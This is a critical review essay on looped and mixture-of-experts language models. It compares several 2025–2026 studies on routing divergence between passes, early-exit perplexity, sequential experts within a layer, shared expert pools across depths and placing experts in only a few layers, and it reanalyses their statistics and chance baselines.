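In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models, each in an ordinary and a looped version. The ordinary models had 16 layers, and the looped ones had eight layers that ran twice. Each expert layer ran two of its eight experts. At the largest compute budget, perplexity was 34.8 for both ordinary models, 36.2 for the looped dense model and 35.9 for the looped mixture-of-experts model. Looping raised perplexity by 1.4 points with dense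 layers and 1.1 points with experts, so routing reduced the increase by about a fifth.

Lee and colleagues conclude that looped mixture-of-experts models scale better than ordinary dense ones when parameter counts are equal. At equal compute, however, the ordinary dense model had the lower perplexity. The benchmark results were too close to rank the models, with four average scores between 36.9 and 37.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 across six training runs.

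To explain the benefit of experts, Lee and colleagues recorded which two experts each token used on each pass through a layer. Eight experts form 28 possible pairs. If the second choice were random and independent of the first, the chances would be

same pair: 1/28 ≈ 3.6 per cent

no expert in common: 15/28 ≈ 53.6 per cent

| Experts in common | Random choice | Layers 1–6 and 8 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
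| None | 53.6% | 25–53% | 3% |
| One | 42.9% | The rest | 60% |
| Both | 3.6% | 4–14% | 37% |

Most tokens change at least one expert between passes, which Lee and colleagues call routing divergence. But in every layer, the experts chosen in the two passes overlap at least as much as random choices would, and usually more. In layer 7, the passes share 1.34 of their two experts on average, compared with 0.5 by chance. Some of the excess could come from uneven load, since both passes will often select a popular expert.

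The result is still informative because both passes of the looped model use the same router. A token's experts can therefore change between passes only if its state changes, whereas in an ordinary stack they can also change because the next layer's router reads different directions. After eight layers of updates, the part of the state that layer 7's router reads has changed much less than the part that the other routers read. Lee and colleagues suggest that layer 7 stabilizes the state before the output, but they didn't test this.

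They also didn't test whether using different experts on each pass causes the benefit. A direct test would train a looped model that must reuse its first-pass experts on the second pass. Their closest evidence comes from models with 32 layers in total, where they doubled the number of experts to 16 and still ran two. This lowered the loss by 0.003 with two passes and by 0.019 with four. The larger gain with four passes fits their explanation, since extra experts should help more when each layer has to perform more functions, but each figure comes from a single comparison.

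The small scale limits all of these results. By Lee and colleagues' compute formula, the ordinary dense model was trained on only about 680 million tokens, while OLMoE was trained on 5 trillion. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model was no better than the dense one at equal compute, which suggests that training was too short for experts to improve performance.

Looping looks better in a larger experiment. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes LoopMoE, a looped model with 3 billion parameters that beat a matched ordinary mixture-of-experts model on eight of nine benchmarks after 200 billion training tokens. According to *LatentLoop* (2026), that comparison matched total parameters as well as compute, so LoopMoE could use the parameters saved by looping in other parts of the model. LoopMoE also adjusts its normalization on each pass, so its success can't be credited to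 routing alone.

### Do expert layers refine less steadily?

If the state holds an improving estimate of the next token, a model should be able to stop early with a usable prediction. Lee and colleagues tested this by applying the final normalization and output map to intermediate states, as the logit lens does. A token exits when the resulting distribution is certain enough, and they tested two rules for deciding this. The entropy rule requires the distribution to be concentrated on few tokens, and the confidence rule requires a large gap between the two highest probabilities. The table gives perplexity at full depth and when early exits save 10 per cent of the compute.

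| Model | Full depth | 10% saved, entropy rule | 10% saved, confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 34.8 | 55.4 | 80.4 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 34.8 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Looped dense | 36.2 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| Looped mixture-of-experts | 35.9 | 51.0 | 54.1 |

Early exits under the entropy rule harm the ordinary mixture-of-experts model much more than the dense one. This could mean that routed layers refine the prediction less steadily, or only that the output map decodes their intermediate states poorly.

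The other measurements favour the second explanation. Under the confidence rule, the ordinary mixture-of-experts model does slightly better than the dense one. With 32 layers and the entropy rule, it does worse than the dense model when early exits save 10 per cent of the compute (54.4 against 49.7) but better when they save 30 per cent (159 against 184). A real difference in refinement shouldn't depend so much on the exit rule or the amount of compute saved.

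The entropy rule also gives the ordinary models more chances to fail. They can exit after any of 15 layers, while the looped models can exit only at the end of the first pass. A token in an ordinary model therefore exits at the first layer where a misread state gives a low-entropy prediction. For the confidence rule, Lee and colleagues gave the ordinary models a single exit after layer 7, which makes the comparison fairer.

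The size of the errors points to misreading too. An exit after layer 7 of 16 saves 9/16 of a token's compute, so about 18 per cent of tokens must exit to save 10 per cent overall. If all the damage falls on those tokens, the average cost for each one in the mixture-of-experts model is

ln(76.3 / 34.8) / 0.18 ≈ 4.4 nats

so the correct token gets about an eightieth of its final probability. Yet these were the tokens on which the early prediction looked most certain. A rough estimate that the output map read correctly would be uncertain, not confidently wrong. The corresponding cost is 4.7 nats in the dense model, so routing isn't the cause.

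In the looped mixture-of-experts model, the same calculation gives about 2 nats. About 65 per cent of its tokens are close to their final prediction after eight layers, compared with about 30 per cent in the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that each pass ends with the layers that also produce the final output, so training has adapted them to the output map. A tuned lens for each model would show how much of the remaining difference is due to readability.

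### Sequential experts within a layer

Depth can also grow inside a layer if a few experts run first and others then work on the updated state. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tests this in models with about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 single-neuron experts. It compares a layout that runs 12 experts at once with one that runs four in each of three steps, along with three variations.

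| Layout | Perplexity (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| One step of 12 experts | 34.22 |
| One step of 12, with a learned scale for the update | 34.10 |
| Three steps of four | 34.65 |
| Three steps of four, with separate routing weights for each step | 34.05 |
| One to four steps, depending on the layer | 34.60 |

All ten pairs of layouts passed a statistical test for equivalence within about one point of perplexity. Early in training, the sequential layouts were up to 8.8 per cent better, but by the end of the main runs the three-step layout was about 2 per cent worse than the single-step layout.

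One reason is that the steps largely repeat one another. In the plain three-step model, the updates from the first two steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.805. A single step with a longer update could do much the same, and the learned scale in the second row grew from 3.0 to 5.0. Separate routing weights reduced the cosine similarity to 0.049 and improved perplexity by 0.6 points over the plain three-step model. That is several times the variation between runs, so the steps benefited from doing different work. But perplexity stayed within the range of the other layouts and wasn't clearly better than when all 12 experts ran at once.

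However, the test was unlikely to find a large effect. A dense model with 12 neurons per layer and no router reached a perplexity of 34.49, well within one point of every layout, so by the same standard routing itself makes no difference. If choosing among 1,024 experts adds so little over 12 fixed neurons, the order in which the chosen experts run can't add much either. The layers do matter, since removing all the experts' writes raised perplexity to 494. Changing the router made a larger difference. A standard linear router with five times as many routing parameters reached 32.76, and most of that gain remained when Ternovtsii and Bilak enlarged their own router to match.

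*Chain-of-Experts* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from sequential experts. The model has four layers, each with 63 routed experts and one shared expert. Replacing one step of eight experts with two steps of four lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 1.20 to 1.12 for the same amount of expert computation. When both steps were forced to use the same experts, the loss stayed at around 1.5, worse than with a single step. The looped models of Lee and colleagues lack this control, although the repetition in *Chain-of-Experts* is inside one layer.

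Another variant added the original state back only after both steps, not after each one. Its loss was 1.21, so the benefit also depended on each step adding its update to a running state. When all of a layer's experts ran at every step, a second step helped little. Both results fit the idea that extra depth is useful when routing makes each step compute something different.

Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that composing experts helps with mathematics but not with ordinary text, though training length may explain more of the difference in results. When Wang, Pan and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps, the sequential version learned faster at first but ended with a similar loss, on both mathematics and general text. Both teams used 32,768 tokens per training step, and Ternovtsii and Bilak still saw an advantage for sequential experts between 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Sequential experts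 sped up early learning in both studies, but neither study showed a lasting benefit at equal compute. Running two steps of eight experts lowered the final loss but doubled the expert computation.

Wang, Pan and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the larger number of expert combinations, which they put at 823 times as many. Their own formula gives

C(64, 4)² / C(64, 8) ≈ 91

and most of those combinations may never be useful.

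Two further tests by Ternovtsii and Bilak bear on whether the steps refine an estimate. At the end of training, the sets of experts used in different steps had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.97. Replacing one of a set's four experts lowers the overlap to 0.6, so only about one set in 13 changed. Yet forcing every step to use the first step's routing raised perplexity by 7.6 per cent. The few changes may be unusually important, or the increase may come from freezing the gate weights, which the intervention also appears to have done.

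The second test used a smaller model and limited the number of steps throughout training. The model ran one step at first, then randomly one or two, and finally randomly one to three. It did almost as well after one step (318.6) as after three (316.1). The normally trained model was much worse after one step (366.5) but better after three (302.5). Training for a usable estimate at every step therefore made the final estimate worse, while normal training produced steps that depended on one another.

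The layout may matter little even if individual experts have distinct functions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, a companion paper by Ternovtsii and Bilak, tests this by blocking single experts in the same kind of model. Blocking one that promotes words about time lowered the probability of those words by 34 per cent on suitable prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a random expert out of 1,024 would rarely have been running. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, also because they rarely ran.

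Ternovtsii and Bilak also checked whether separately trained models develop the same experts. For each expert in one model, they found the best match in the other by comparing the 20 words that each promotes most. The average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, which they describe as about 500 times chance. But their chance figure of 0.0003 is for a single random pair, while each expert's score is the best of 1,024 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the best random match would usually share one word, for an overlap of 1/39 ≈ 0.026. The measured overlap is therefore only five or six times chance. Separately trained models develop some of the same functions, but their experts match only loosely.

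### One pool of experts for every depth

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each expert belongs to one layer from the start. *UniPool* examines whether this is a good arrangement. It tested random routing in a single deep layer of three existing models, and average accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These losses are small, but any one layer plays only a small role. Guessing would score about 35 per cent on these tasks, so Qwen1.5-MoE lost about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance. If all 24 layers contributed equally, each would account for about 4 per cent. Shared experts also kept running in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. To show that the experts are interchangeable, the experiment would need a control that removes the layer's routed writes. If that did no more damage than random routing, the randomly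 chosen experts would be contributing nothing useful.

*UniPool* trains models whose layers have separate routers but share one pool of experts. The pool holds as many experts as the separate layers would have had in total, and each layer still runs one expert per token. In some models, the layers share the pool only for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps, after which each expert belongs to a single layer. The table gives the test loss for a model with 12 layers.

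| How layers get their experts | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Separate experts from the start | 1.932 |
| Shared pool, then a random division among layers | 1.917 |
| Shared pool, then a division based on use | 1.903 |
| Shared pool throughout | 1.903 |

Half of the improvement comes from briefly sharing the experts between layers, and half from then giving each expert to a layer that was already using it. If all layers did the same kind of work, a random division of the experts should have done as well. The experts had therefore become suited to particular depths within the first 3 per cent of training, and the remaining 97 per cent did not fully compensate for a bad match. The difference is only 0.013 nats, or 1.3 per cent in perplexity, but it is several times the variation between runs.

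Some experts remain useful at more than one depth. When a 36-layer model kept its pool throughout training, a token passed through about 30 different experts on average, so about six of its 36 choices were repeats, compared with about two if experts were chosen at random from the pool. In the 12-layer model, repeats were no more common than chance. Pools with half the usual number of experts also beat ordinary models with 24 and 36 layers. So the best arrangement seems to lie between one set of functions for all depths and a completely separate set for each. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) similarly recommends that looped models share experts across the layers of the block but keep separate attention weights.

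Random routing lowers accuracy more in pooled models. In 24-layer models, randomizing one layer lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with separate experts and by 3.3 points in the pooled model, with each expert assigned to the layer that used it. *UniPool* interprets the larger drop as a sign that the pooled experts had become more specialized. However, accuracy after randomization was almost identical in the two models, at 43.8 per cent. The pooled model had started higher and lost its whole advantage, so the larger drop may reflect how much it gained from good routing rather than how different its experts are.

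*UniPool* also tests whether repetition helps by running the expert part of each layer twice with the same router. In the 12-layer model with separate experts, this lowered the loss from 1.932 to 1.908. The second pass also doubled the expert computation, and no version ran two of the same eight experts in parallel for comparison, so the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than from applying experts again to the updated state.

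### Experts in only a few layers

*Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (Sun and Waleffe, 2026) removes about two thirds of the expert layers from its models, which should make them worse if every depth needs its own choice of experts. The models are hybrids that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry information between positions with a recurrent rule. The largest unmodified model has 31.5 billion parameters and 23 expert layers. The modified version has eight expert layers, each with more and wider experts, plus eight dense feed-forward layers and seven additional Mamba-2 layers. Total and active parameter counts are almost the same.

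At five sizes from 2 to 31.5 billion parameters, the final losses within each pair of models differed by no more than a few thousandths. In the largest pair, the number of routed experts that run for each token fell from 138 to 56. A model can therefore reach nearly the same loss with far fewer routing decisions, as long as other layers do some of the work. The experiment doesn't show that the removed expert layers were useless, because the added layers may have replaced what they did.

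In the 2-billion-parameter models, Sun and Waleffe measured the cosine similarity between the state after each layer and the final state. The similarity rose fairly smoothly in the ordinary model, but in the altered model it rose in steps, with large changes at the expert layers and small ones in between. Sun and Waleffe interpret the small changes as refinements.

Unrelated updates of equal length would also produce a smooth rise, so the rise alone isn't evidence of refinement. The difference between the curves mainly shows that the altered model concentrates its changes in a few layers, as expected, since those layers hold much larger experts. Still, the two models predict text equally well, so a model doesn't need to approach its final state gradually to make good predictions.

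Experts don't have to appear at every depth, but their placement and the order of the other layers affect how well the model learns. Sun and Waleffe trained 21 models with the same layers in random orders, excluding orders that looked obviously bad. All 21 had a higher loss than the regular arrangement, which spaces the expert, dense and attention layers evenly among the Mamba-2 layers.
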